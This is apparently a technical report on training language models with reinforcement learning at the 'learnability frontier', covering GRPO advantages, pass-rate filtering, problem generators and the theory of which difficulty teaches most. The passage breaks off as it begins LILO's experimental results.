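# Training at the learnability frontier with generators that search for failures

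## The training loop and the measure of difficulty

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and since late 2024 their developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the answer. A model learns almost nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong. Training at the learnability frontier means training the model on problems it solves only some of the time. Developers either select these problems from an existing collection or build a second model to generate them.

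### Eight attempts at one sum

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the core of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating the process on the same questions. In this report, the solver is the model being trained, and an attempt is one answer it produces. The solver samples each token from learned probabilities, so its attempts at the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different final answers. The attempts at one question form a group, and the number of attempts in it is the group size, G.

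One of Lambert's examples, finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, illustrates the whole loop. The answer is 77. The checker is a few lines of code that find the final number in the solver's text and compare it with 77. An attempt scores 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't, regardless of the reasoning that precedes the answer. For a programming problem, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run the solver's program on inputs with known outputs. For formal mathematics, it can be the compiler of a proof language such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. Some answers are hard to check mechanically, and a second language model can check those instead. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used one in *MagicBeanStalk* to train a small model on questions about corporate credit agreements.

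Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at the sum and three of them reach 77. The measured pass rate, s, is 3/8, or 0.375. The advantage of an attempt is its score minus the group's average score, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the five wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update penalizes all of a wrong attempt, even if its first half is sound. The method still works because, over many attempts, the habits that tend to come before correct answers become more probable relative to other habits.

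Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO adds one step, dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In this example, that turns +0.625 into about +1.29 and −0.375 into about −0.77. Some later variants drop the division because, as Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to questions that the solver nearly always or nearly never answers correctly.

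Now suppose that all eight attempts reach 77. Each scores 1, so the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. If all eight fail, each scores 0, the average is 0, and the advantages are again zero. In both cases the solver has used as much computation as usual to write eight full answers, but they contribute nothing to the update.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Measured pass rate s | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | s(1 − s) |
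|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column estimates what Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call learnability. If p is the true pass rate, the probability that the current solver answers the question correctly, then learnability is p(1 − p), the variance of success. It is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds and largest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. A mathematical argument relates learnability to how much a single update can improve the solver. The learnability frontier, which Lu and colleagues call the Goldilocks band, is the set of problems with p strictly between 0 and 1. This set changes during training. Once the solver answers the sum-of-primes question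 correctly in all eight attempts, that question has left the frontier, and with luck a question it used to fail every time has entered.

### How good the measurement is

Developers see only s, a noisy estimate of p from a handful of attempts. If the true pass rate on the sum is 0.375, the standard error with eight attempts is about 0.17, so two or four correct answers would be as unremarkable as three. The noise causes more trouble when p is close to 0 or 1. If the solver gets a problem right one time in ten, it will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the problem will then look impossible.

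Lu and colleagues collected about 1,250 maths problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had failed in all eight attempts. When they sampled the same model again, with no training in between, it solved 9.5% of them at least once. A model that samples at random has a tiny chance of solving almost any problem, so in practice the frontier consists of the problems it solves in some but not all of the attempts that the developer can pay for.

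A problem's pass rate also depends on the solver and the maximum answer length. When Lu and colleagues kept the problems fixed and changed the solver, 32.3% of the problems moved between the categories always failed, sometimes solved and always solved. When they kept the solver fixed and raised the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems with no correct attempt fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Both tests left out most of the easy problems. An attempt that hits the length limit in the middle of its reasoning normally scores 0 even if the solver was on the right track. A label such as "too hard" therefore means little unless it is reported with the solver, the length limit and the number of attempts.

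### The generator and how to steer it

The generator is the model or procedure in the training loop that makes problems for the solver. Researchers also call it a challenger, proposer, conjecturer, teacher or adversary. When the generator and solver both learn in response to each other, the training is a form of self-play.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a full loop of this kind for formal mathematics. They started with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean and wanted the solver to prove as many as possible. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the generator wrote a related but simpler one. The solver made eight attempts at every statement, old and new, and the Lean compiler checked the proofs. The solver's update then made its successful proofs more likely, leaving out statements it already proved more than half the time. The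 generator's update used a reward for each new statement, which was the product of two scores. The first score measured difficulty. It was zero if no attempt had succeeded or if the statement was among the easiest 30% of its batch, and otherwise it grew as the solver's pass rate fell. The second was a grade for relevance and clarity, given by a third copy of the same starting model.

Nothing makes a generator hit the frontier by itself, and researchers steer it in four main ways.

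- Filtering leaves the generator as it is and throws away what misses. Developers measure the solver's pass rate on each candidate problem and keep a middle band. Lambert gives 20% to 80% as a common choice, with 16 attempts per problem as an example. This works just as well on problems that people wrote.
- A difficulty reward trains the generator itself and pays it according to the solver's measured pass rate. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) summarises three such systems. Absolute Zero rewards tasks that its model solves only some of the time, R-Zero rewards questions on which the solver agrees with its own most common answer about half the time, and STP rewards conjectures that its prover proves only occasionally.
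- Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a problem and the solver's score. In the system PAIRED, as *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) describes it, the generator maximises the gap between the solver and a second agent, and so gains nothing from an environment in which both fail.
- Measured progress means favouring the problems after which the solver actually improves. It comes closest to what developers want, and it is awkward to obtain, since somebody has to run the training before there is any progress to measure.

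Some generators, called attackers, have the narrower aim of making the solver fail. An attacker might plant a bug in a program that the solver must repair, or write an input that breaks the solver's code.

### History: from the classroom to simulated robots

The idea that a learner gains most from work just beyond its present ability predates the algorithms. Its best-known form is the zone of proximal development, which the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described in the early 1930s. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated 2017), Vygotsky gives the example of two children who both test at a mental age of seven when they work alone. With leading questions and demonstrations, one can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other reaches only the level of seven and a half. The zone is the distance between what a child can do with help and what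 the same child can do alone, and Vygotsky thought that good teaching runs ahead of development and works within this zone. Machine-learning researchers have kept the intuition but redefined the zone. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes it as tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy, and measures it by the learner's probability of success, p. The method favours tasks with a high value of p(p* − p), where p* is the best probability that any version of the learner could reach. When p* is 1, this value is p(1 − p), which is learnability. This definition leaves out help from a teacher, so the connection to Vygotsky is looser than the frequent citations suggest. Methods that give a solver hints on problems it always fails are closer to what he meant.

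Two projects from 2017 trained generators based on the intuition, and Bailey and colleagues trace present-day self-play of this kind to both. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops, and Bob must then undo or repeat what she did. Her reward is the time he takes minus the time she took, and never less than zero, so her best policy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never saw a long journey, while a trained Alice made her tasks harder as he improved. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach different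 places. After each round they labelled a goal as suitable if the robot had reached it in between 10% and 90% of its tries, trained a generator to produce more such goals, and trained the robot on those. Any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave essentially the same result. Both projects had an advantage that writers of maths problems lack, because Alice had just carried out the task she set, at least when Bob had to repeat it, and it is easy to check whether a robot has arrived somewhere.

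### Why the supply of problems became a concern

For some years, problem generators received little attention in language-model training because people had already written a great many problems. Strong models now reliably solve most of the openly available ones. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 maths problems from widely used training sets and gave gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of the problems, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and solved the rest, roughly four in five, every time. About 88% of the collection would therefore have added nothing to an update based on those attempts. Training on the whole collection, with a shorter length limit, raised the model's average on eight maths benchmarks from 61.2 to 62.3. The 88% figure describes one strong model and one collection, and many more of the same problems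 would probably be useful for training a weaker model. As a model improves, it starts to solve more of them every time, and those stop being useful.

Other developers report the same thing in their own training runs. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that a small model training on hard maths stopped improving under ordinary GRPO once it had exhausted the problems it could already partly solve. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) had only 919 training tasks, and notes that the effective number was smaller because the solver learned mainly from tasks on which its results were inconsistent. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that plateaus usually came from prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible within the length and number of attempts allowed, or faults in the data or the checker that made a shortcut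 easier than real reasoning. Training for more steps was an inefficient way to fix any of these problems.

As Foster and colleagues' solver neared 95% accuracy on its training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their search began to find too few questions with high learnability. Within a single run, they had to double the number of candidates it searched for each batch. People can write harder problems, but Foster and colleagues put the spending on new datasets in the millions of pounds, and Lu and colleagues expect good human-made problems to become scarcer as developers run out of internet data. A generator is the obvious alternative, but it has to keep learning. When Bailey and colleagues froze theirs, the solver soon mastered the range of problems the generator could produce.

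## Why problems solved some of the time teach the most

Advantages are zero when a problem is always or never solved, but that doesn't explain why a pass rate of one half should be better than one tenth, or by how much. The explanation starts from a short, exact calculus result. Every claim about the best pass rate also relies on some further assumption, and some of these assumptions are better than others.

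### The gradient of the pass rate

For a given problem, let π(y) be the probability that the solver writes the answer y. The pass rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers. Its gradient, ∇p, lists how fast p changes as each of the solver's parameters (its internal numbers) increases. A small training step along ∇p raises p more than a step of the same size in any other direction, and a longer gradient means a larger rise.

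Every answer also has a score vector, ∇log π(y), which is the direction that makes that answer more probable. (The name has nothing to do with the score of 0 or 1 from the checker.) Let μ₊ be the average score vector of the solver's correct attempts and μ₋ the average for its wrong ones. Three steps relate them to ∇p:

1. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), adding up the correct answers gives ∇p = pμ₊.
2. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Hence pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋ = 0, or pμ₊ = −(1 − p)μ₋.
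3. Split pμ₊ into (1 − p)·pμ₊ and p·pμ₊, and use step 2 to replace the second pμ₊. The result is ∇p = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The first factor is learnability. The second measures how much the parameter changes that would make correct answers more likely differ from those that would make wrong answers more likely.

Many papers keep the first factor and drop the second. *VICO* (2026), which trains models that read images, derives the same product but argues that limits on the size of each update bound the second factor, making the learning signal proportional to p(1 − p). But the second factor can still vary a great deal from problem to problem within those bounds. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) treats a similar term more carefully, noting that it depends on the question and the model, so the factor containing p does not alone determine the size of the gradient.

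The second factor is the gradient of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). Saying that the signal is proportional to p(1 − p) therefore assumes that training can shift the log-odds of every problem equally easily. This is exactly true for a toy solver whose only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the right answer over a single wrong one. The slope of p with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5.

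If the toy solver has to get ten steps right in a row, the slope no longer peaks at a pass rate of one half. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, and the parameter is the log-odds of q. Then the pass rate is p = q¹⁰, and its slope is 10p(1 − q), which peaks at q = 10/11, where p is 0.39. For longer chains the best pass rate falls towards 0.37, which is still intermediate.

The length of the gradient also understates how much less a training step improves problems with pass rates near 0 or 1. A small step of size η along ∇p raises p by about η times the squared length of ∇p, a standard approximation that Foster and colleagues also use. If the second factor is the same for all problems, the increase in p from one step is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). A pass rate of 0.1 then rises 13% as much as a pass rate of 0.5, and a pass rate of 0.01 rises less than 0.2% as much.

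### Groups whose attempts disagree

A real update rests on a handful of attempts. The chance that all G of them succeed is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G, so the chance that they disagree is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this quantity to choose training problems and calls it learnability, but this report uses that term only for p(1 − p). For two attempts, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), so learnability is half the chance that exactly one succeeds.

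If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. The chance stays at about 0.9 or higher from p = 0.25 to p = 0.75, and larger groups widen this range. At p = 0.01, a developer needs 69 attempts for an even chance of a mixed group.

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the update averaged over many groups is (1 − 1/G)∇p. For eight attempts, that is seven eighths of the true gradient, whatever the pass rate. This average already includes the groups that contribute nothing, so it would be a mistake to multiply the chance of disagreement by p(1 − p). The disagreement formula describes how unevenly the signal is spread across groups. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups contribute nothing and the other 8% produce the whole update.

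Nearly all of those useful groups contain a single correct attempt, so the solver learns from one text, including any odd phrasing or lucky guess in it. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) finds that, for GRPO, the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of correct attempts in the group. *SPEED-RL* (2025) argues that, for several algorithms, noise dominates the estimated gradient near pass rates of 0% and 100%. This noise is a second reason to avoid the extremes, and it would apply even if the true gradient there were fairly large.

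*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists five measures of learning signal that all peak at a pass rate of one half. They include the chance that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, and the number of pairs made of one correct and one wrong attempt, which for eight attempts is 16 in an even split and 7 when only one succeeds. All five measures stay the same when the pass rate p is swapped for 1 − p, and any single-peaked curve with that symmetry must peak at one half, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The paper also clarifies that one half is the target pass rate for problems during training, not for the finished model.

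### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation √(s(1 − s)), where s is the measured pass rate. In very large groups s is close to p, so the average update becomes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). Substituting the formula for ∇p gives √(p(1 − p))(μ₊ − μ₋). The division therefore replaces the factor p(1 − p) with its square root, which is much flatter.

On a single problem, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes only the length of the average update. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, among groups with both successes and failures, the average update still points along the ordinary gradient. Across a batch, however, the division changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a problem with pass rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which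 is about 4.6 at a pass rate of 5% or 95% and 2 at 50%. The division therefore more than doubles the influence of problems near the extremes relative to those solved half the time, an effect known as difficulty bias.

Those weights apply to very large groups. The exact weight for any group size can be derived from a formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025). With eight attempts, a problem solved 5% of the time gets only 1.33 times the weight of one solved 50% of the time, and the ratio never exceeds 1.43, however rare success becomes. The ratio is limited because a lone correct attempt among eight gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whatever the problem's true pass rate.

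The table shows the size of the average update relative to its size at p = 0.5, assuming μ₊ − μ₋ is the same for every problem. The figures for p and 1 − p are identical.

| Pass rate p | Chance that 8 attempts disagree | Update without division | GRPO, 8 attempts | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
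| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Under GRPO, the update is still largest at a pass rate of one half, but aiming for that rate makes less difference. Training at a pass rate of 0.25 instead shrinks the update by a quarter without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and by less than a fifth with it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for the change in the pass rate itself, which is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) under GRPO and to [p(1 − p)]^2 without the division.

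### An upper bound: the theorem in LILO

The most direct attempt to turn learnability into a theorem about training is Theorem 3.1 in the LILO paper by Foster and colleagues. It makes two assumptions. The reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, and for every pair of tokens, the inner product of their score vectors is uncorrelated with the product of their advantages. Write S for the sum of the token score vectors in one attempt. For an advantage equal to the score minus its average, the theorem then states that

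‖∇p‖² ≤ (average of ‖S‖²) × p(1 − p).

A small step improves the pass rate by about η‖∇p‖², so the improvement is at most η times the right-hand side. Foster and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of maths problems and found correlations no larger than about 0.05. In this version of the theorem, where all tokens share one advantage, the second assumption is unnecessary because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound.

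The theorem gives only an upper bound on the solver's improvement. When the variance p(1 − p) is zero, the improvement must be zero. When the variance is at its maximum of 0.25, the bound is high, but the actual improvement can be anywhere below it, including zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that problems with variance teach the solver much.

Another part of the same theorem shows how loose such an upper bound can be. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm in this family, uses the raw score as the advantage, and its bound contains p where the other version has p(1 − p). The bound is therefore largest at p = 1, where the true gradient, which is the same for both algorithms, is exactly zero.

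Foster and colleagues also measured the correlation between learnability and the squared length of the gradient. With the average subtracted from the score, it was 0.15 on GSM8K and 0.43 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For PPO, an algorithm that estimates an advantage for each token, it was 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH. Squaring these correlations shows that learnability accounts for between 2% and about half of the variation. Much of the rest presumably comes from the factor μ₊ − μ₋, which the simple explanation treats as constant.

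The GRPO results fit the same pattern. On MATH, the correlation fell only from 0.42 to 0.38, even though dividing by the standard deviation removes p from the theorem's upper bound. The update can still depend on p when the bound does not, and the square root in the large-group formula is one reason to expect this.

### A lower bound that fails at one half

An upper bound cannot show that problems of middling difficulty are worth training on, whereas a lower bound could. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer one. Their analysis concerns training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting solver. For each problem, this objective has a known ideal solution: multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Proposition 3.1 concerns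 the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the starting solver and this ideal one. It states that the divergence is at least

p(1 − p)/(2β²),

a quantity that peaks at p = 0.5. The same paper also contains an exact formula for the divergence:

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

The supposed lower bound fails when β = 0.1 and p = 0.5. In that case, e^(1/β) is e¹⁰, about 22,026, and half of that plus 0.5 is about 11,014. The natural logarithm of 11,014 is 9.31, and subtracting p/β = 5 leaves 4.31. The bound is 0.25/0.02 = 12.5, nearly three times as large.

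| Pass rate p | Exact value, β = 0.1 | "Lower bound", β = 0.1 | Exact value, β = 1 | "Lower bound", β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.70 | 4.5 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 12.5 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.035 | 0.045 |

At p = 0.5 the inequality fails for every value of β, though only slightly when β is large. The proof expands the exact formula in powers of 1/β, assumes that 1/β is small, and drops the remainder. The result is a good approximation for large β, when the penalty is so strong that the ideal solver barely differs from the starting one.

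The exact formula also puts the peak below a pass rate of 0.5. Setting its slope to zero gives a peak at β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1), which approaches 0.5 as β grows but is 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 0.1. The divergence is therefore largest for hard problems when the penalty is weak. Some training runs, including the main experiments in *ThinkPrior*, use no penalty, and the formula then has no finite value.

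A more basic difficulty is that the divergence measures how far away the ideal solver is, not how quickly training gets there. At β = 0.1, the most distant target belongs to problems with a pass rate of 0.1, yet groups of eight attempts at such a problem often contribute nothing to training. Bae and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on policy improvement, which is a stronger claim than the proposition makes. That claim also can't be right if improvement means a rise in the pass rate, since no probability can rise by 12.5. Their experiments, in which GRPO did better on problems with middling pass rates, are evidence that doesn't depend on the proposition.

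Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, repeated the analysis with GRPO's normalised scores. The leading term became 1/(2β²) for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so by that term all these values are equally good and no single one is best. Their calculation uses the same expansion in 1/β and has the same limits. They kept one dependence on p from outside this calculation: the absolute advantages in a GRPO group sum to 2G√(s(1 − s)).

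They then tested weighting each problem by √(s(1 − s)) in self-distillation, where a copy of the model that can see feedback on an attempt acts as the model's teacher. This consistently worked better than weighting by s(1 − s). The comparison used one model with 8 billion parameters and a training method other than GRPO, so it only modestly supports the flatter curve.

### Expected improvement when tasks are independent

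Tzannetos and colleagues reached p(1 − p) in a different way, by choosing a learner simple enough that they could calculate its improvement exactly instead of bounding it. Each of the learner's tasks has two actions. The good action reaches the goal with probability p*, and the bad one never does. The learner uses REINFORCE and has separate parameters for each task, so practice on one doesn't affect the others.

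Suppose the learner currently picks the good action with probability a. Its pass rate is p = p*a. A failed attempt earns nothing and changes nothing. After a success, the parameters move towards their ideal values by 2η(1 − a), which is large if the learner still often picks the bad action. Multiplying by the chance of success gives the expected improvement:

2ηp(1 − p/p*).

The best pass rate is p*/2, where p* is the pass rate of a perfect learner. This equals one half only if a perfect learner would always succeed. If luck limits a perfect learner to 60%, the best pass rate is 30%. When the task is to guess a coin flip, p and p* are both 0.5, so the expected improvement is zero even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum. In practice nobody knows p*, and Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments.

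*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) interprets p(1 − p) as a rough expected improvement, where the pass rate p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. This explains the formula's appeal well, provided the learner gains nothing from failures.

An appendix by Tzannetos and colleagues drops that condition and assumes that every attempt moves the learner some fraction of the way to its best possible pass rate, p*, with a success moving it further than a failure. If p* is 1 and a failure moves the learner a fifth as far as a success, the best problem to train on is one with a pass rate of 0.375. If a failure moves the learner at least half as far as a success, the hardest available problem is the best choice. In language-model training, wrong attempts have negative advantages when their group also contains correct ones, so those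 failures affect the model too, but the toy learner is too simple to estimate how much.

### Objectives that favour harder problems

The best pass rate also depends on what the training algorithm maximises, as Davis and Recht show for several common algorithms. REINFORCE maximises the pass rate p itself, averaged over problems. GRPO with very large groups maximises 2·arcsin(√p). Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Rejection sampling, which trains the solver only on its correct attempts, comes close to maximising log p. All four quantities rise with p, so on a single problem, maximising any of them means maximising p. They differ in how much weight they give a gain on a hard problem compared with an equal gain on an easy one.

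The factor in front of μ₊ − μ₋ depends on the objective. For the log-odds, the factor is 1, so no pass rate is better than any other. For log p, it is 1 − p, which is largest for the hardest problems.

Rejection sampling still needs at least one correct attempt, so the optimal pass rate is above zero. With eight attempts, the average update is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)⁸), where the second factor is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If μ₊ − μ₋ is constant, the update is longest at p = 0.24 with eight attempts and at p = 0.06 with 64. If we instead measure the immediate rise in the pass rate, the optimum under log p with very large groups is p = 1/3.

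*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops an algorithm that similarly gives harder problems more weight and produces larger gradients on them. In tests on mazes and GSM8K, the solver produced at least one correct attempt on a larger share of its training problems than under GRPO. Problems with no correct attempt still contributed nothing, as under every other algorithm in the comparison.

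Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p. All of them have the same optimum if the solver is flexible enough to answer everything correctly. With many problems and limited training, Davis and Recht consider the practical effect of the choice hard to guess. The best pass rate is therefore uncertain too. It is one half for particular objectives under particular assumptions, but a quarter or a third under reasonable alternatives.

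### Effects on other problems

All these formulas describe how practising a problem affects the solver's performance on that same problem. Developers want the solver to do better on target problems, the real tasks it is being trained for, and rarely care about the training problems themselves.

The same calculus extends to this case. Let A be a training problem and B a target problem. A small step along A's gradient changes B's pass rate by about η times the inner product of the two gradients, which equals

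η × p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B) × (D_A · D_B),

where D stands for μ₊ − μ₋ on each problem. The learnability of A is only one factor. The inner product D_A · D_B measures whether the changes that help on A also help on B, and it can be zero or negative. Suppose one training problem has a pass rate of 0.5 and another 0.1, and the second is five times as well aligned with the target. Then the harder problem helps the target 1.8 times as much, despite having barely a third of the learnability.

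Tzannetos and colleagues excluded such effects by assuming that tasks are independent, and left related tasks to later work. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that learnability does not measure whether a question is worth learning, for instance because it resembles the test. In one of their experiments, a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning barely improved, even though they still found many highly learnable questions for it.

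Training on one problem can also make a solver worse at others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models a solver as a mixture of strategies shared by all problems, and training as shifting weight among them. Once different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises the average pass rate lowers the pass rate on at least one problem. For example, a solver might learn to use algebra more often and lose some geometry problems that it used to solve with a diagram, a loss that can't be predicted from the learnability of the algebra problems.

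## Choosing existing problems by measured pass rate

The formulas predict how much one update improves the solver on one problem. Only experiments can show whether choosing problems by pass rate makes the solver better at the target problems. The simplest experiments filter problems people have already written, so they need no generator.

### The filter step by step

LILO, the method that Foster and colleagues propose, runs a filter before every update:

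1. Draw a pool of candidate problems at random. The pool is normally four times the size of the training batch.
2. Sample eight attempts at each candidate and let the checker score them.
3. Compute the measured pass rate s and the estimated learnability s(1 − s).
4. Fill the batch with the problems that have the highest learnability, and discard the rest.
5. Update the solver on the batch, then draw a new pool, because the solver has changed.

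Most other filters replace the ranking in step 4 with a fixed band, commonly 20% to 80%. DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, uses a much wider band. According to *ThinkPrior*, DAPO keeps every group that contains both correct and wrong attempts, and draws more problems until the batch is full. Researchers call this dynamic sampling. Foster and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Llama 4 also used pass rates. Kimi k1.5's developers sampled problems in proportion to 1 − s, which favours hard ones, and Llama 4's developers removed problems with zero advantage.

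The solver has already made a full group of attempts at every problem that dynamic sampling discards. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of attempts needed to fill a batch. If a batch needs B groups of k attempts, and a fraction Φ of the candidates produce mixed results, the solver has to write Bk/Φ attempts. In the collection where gpt-oss-120b had mixed results on only 12.2% of the problems, a batch of 16 problems with eight attempts each would take about 1,050 attempts instead of 128.

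Choosing problems after sampling therefore saves only the work of the update, as the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out, while choosing them beforehand saves attempts too. Several methods try to decide early:

- *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) makes a few trial attempts at each problem and spends the rest of the budget on problems that pass. It keeps hard problems with rare successes and drops nearly solved ones, because the hard ones are moving into the middle range and the nearly solved ones are leaving it.
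- *Early Verdicts* samples one attempt at a time. It accepts a problem once it has seen both a success and a failure, and gives up after a long run of identical results. At a pass rate of one half, this takes about three attempts on average. (The paper's text says two, but its formula gives three.)
- *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) predicts which problems are worth sampling, which typically adds negligible cost to ordinary training.

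### How often the filter gets it wrong

Suppose a filter keeps problems with a measured pass rate between 20% and 80%, based on eight attempts. It then keeps a problem if the solver gets two to six attempts right. With a true pass rate of 0.5, all 256 sequences of successes and failures are equally likely, and 238 of them contain two to six successes, so the filter keeps the problem 93% of the time. With a true pass rate of 0.05, the solver fails every attempt 66.3% of the time and succeeds exactly once 27.9% of the time, so the filter keeps the problem 5.7% of the time.

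| True pass rate p | Passes with 5 attempts | Passes with 8 attempts | Passes with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 19% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 93% | 98% |

An error rate of 6% can still matter if very hard problems are common. In a collection with ten problems at p = 0.05 for every one at p = 0.5, the hard ones would make up 38% of the problems that pass the filter.

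The harm this does depends on how developers use the trial attempts. If they train on those same eight attempts, a hard problem that was wrongly selected includes at least two real successes, and its average update points in the same direction as that of any other mixed group. If they sample eight new attempts instead, about two thirds of the time the solver will fail all eight and the problem will contribute nothing.

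The column for five attempts shows how much it can matter whether the band includes its end points. Only two or three successes out of five give a measured pass rate strictly between 20% and 80%, so the filter rejects more than a third of the problems whose true pass rate is 50%. Including the end points would keep 94% of those problems, but also 23% of the problems whose true pass rate is 5%.

### Filtering once or at every step

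Measuring every problem once before training and keeping a fixed selection takes less compute than filtering at every step. Bae and colleagues compared the two methods. Their solver was Qwen2.5-3B, which they had fine-tuned on about 1,100 worked solutions before training it for 256 updates. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 16 maths problems.

Plain GRPO averaged 26.3% on five maths benchmarks. Filtering problems once to a 20–80% band, using the solver's starting pass rates, also gave 26.3%. Filtering once with the pass rates of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave 28.4%, and filtering at every step with the solver's current pass rates gave 29.8%.

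The larger model's pass rates worked better than the solver's own, probably because they more closely matched the solver's ability in the middle of the run. On the training problems, the larger model's pass rates were higher than the solver's before training and lower than the solver's afterwards.

Foster and colleagues tried a compromise between the two approaches. They drew half of each batch at random and half from a store of highly learnable problems that they refreshed only periodically, but the solver overfitted badly.

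When problems are filtered at every step, nobody knows in advance how many candidates it will take to fill a batch. Training on whatever passes would make the batch size fluctuate, which can destabilise training. Bae and colleagues keep the batch size fixed by sampling asynchronously. Their system works on many problems in parallel, starting with those it has measured least often. Whenever a group of 16 attempts at a problem finishes, the system adds the group to the batch if its pass rate is within the band, then starts another problem. Once the batch contains 16 problems, the system cancels all unfinished attempts and updates the solver. Problems with long answers are more likely to be cancelled, but a cancelled problem doesn't count as measured, so it stays near the front of the queue.

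### LILO's results and their cost

Foster and colleagues tested LILO with three training algorithms. They trained Rho-Math-1B with PPO and with VinePPO, a variant that samples many continuations from points partway through an answer to estimate which steps helped. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on ORZ57K, a mixed collection of 57,000 maths problems.

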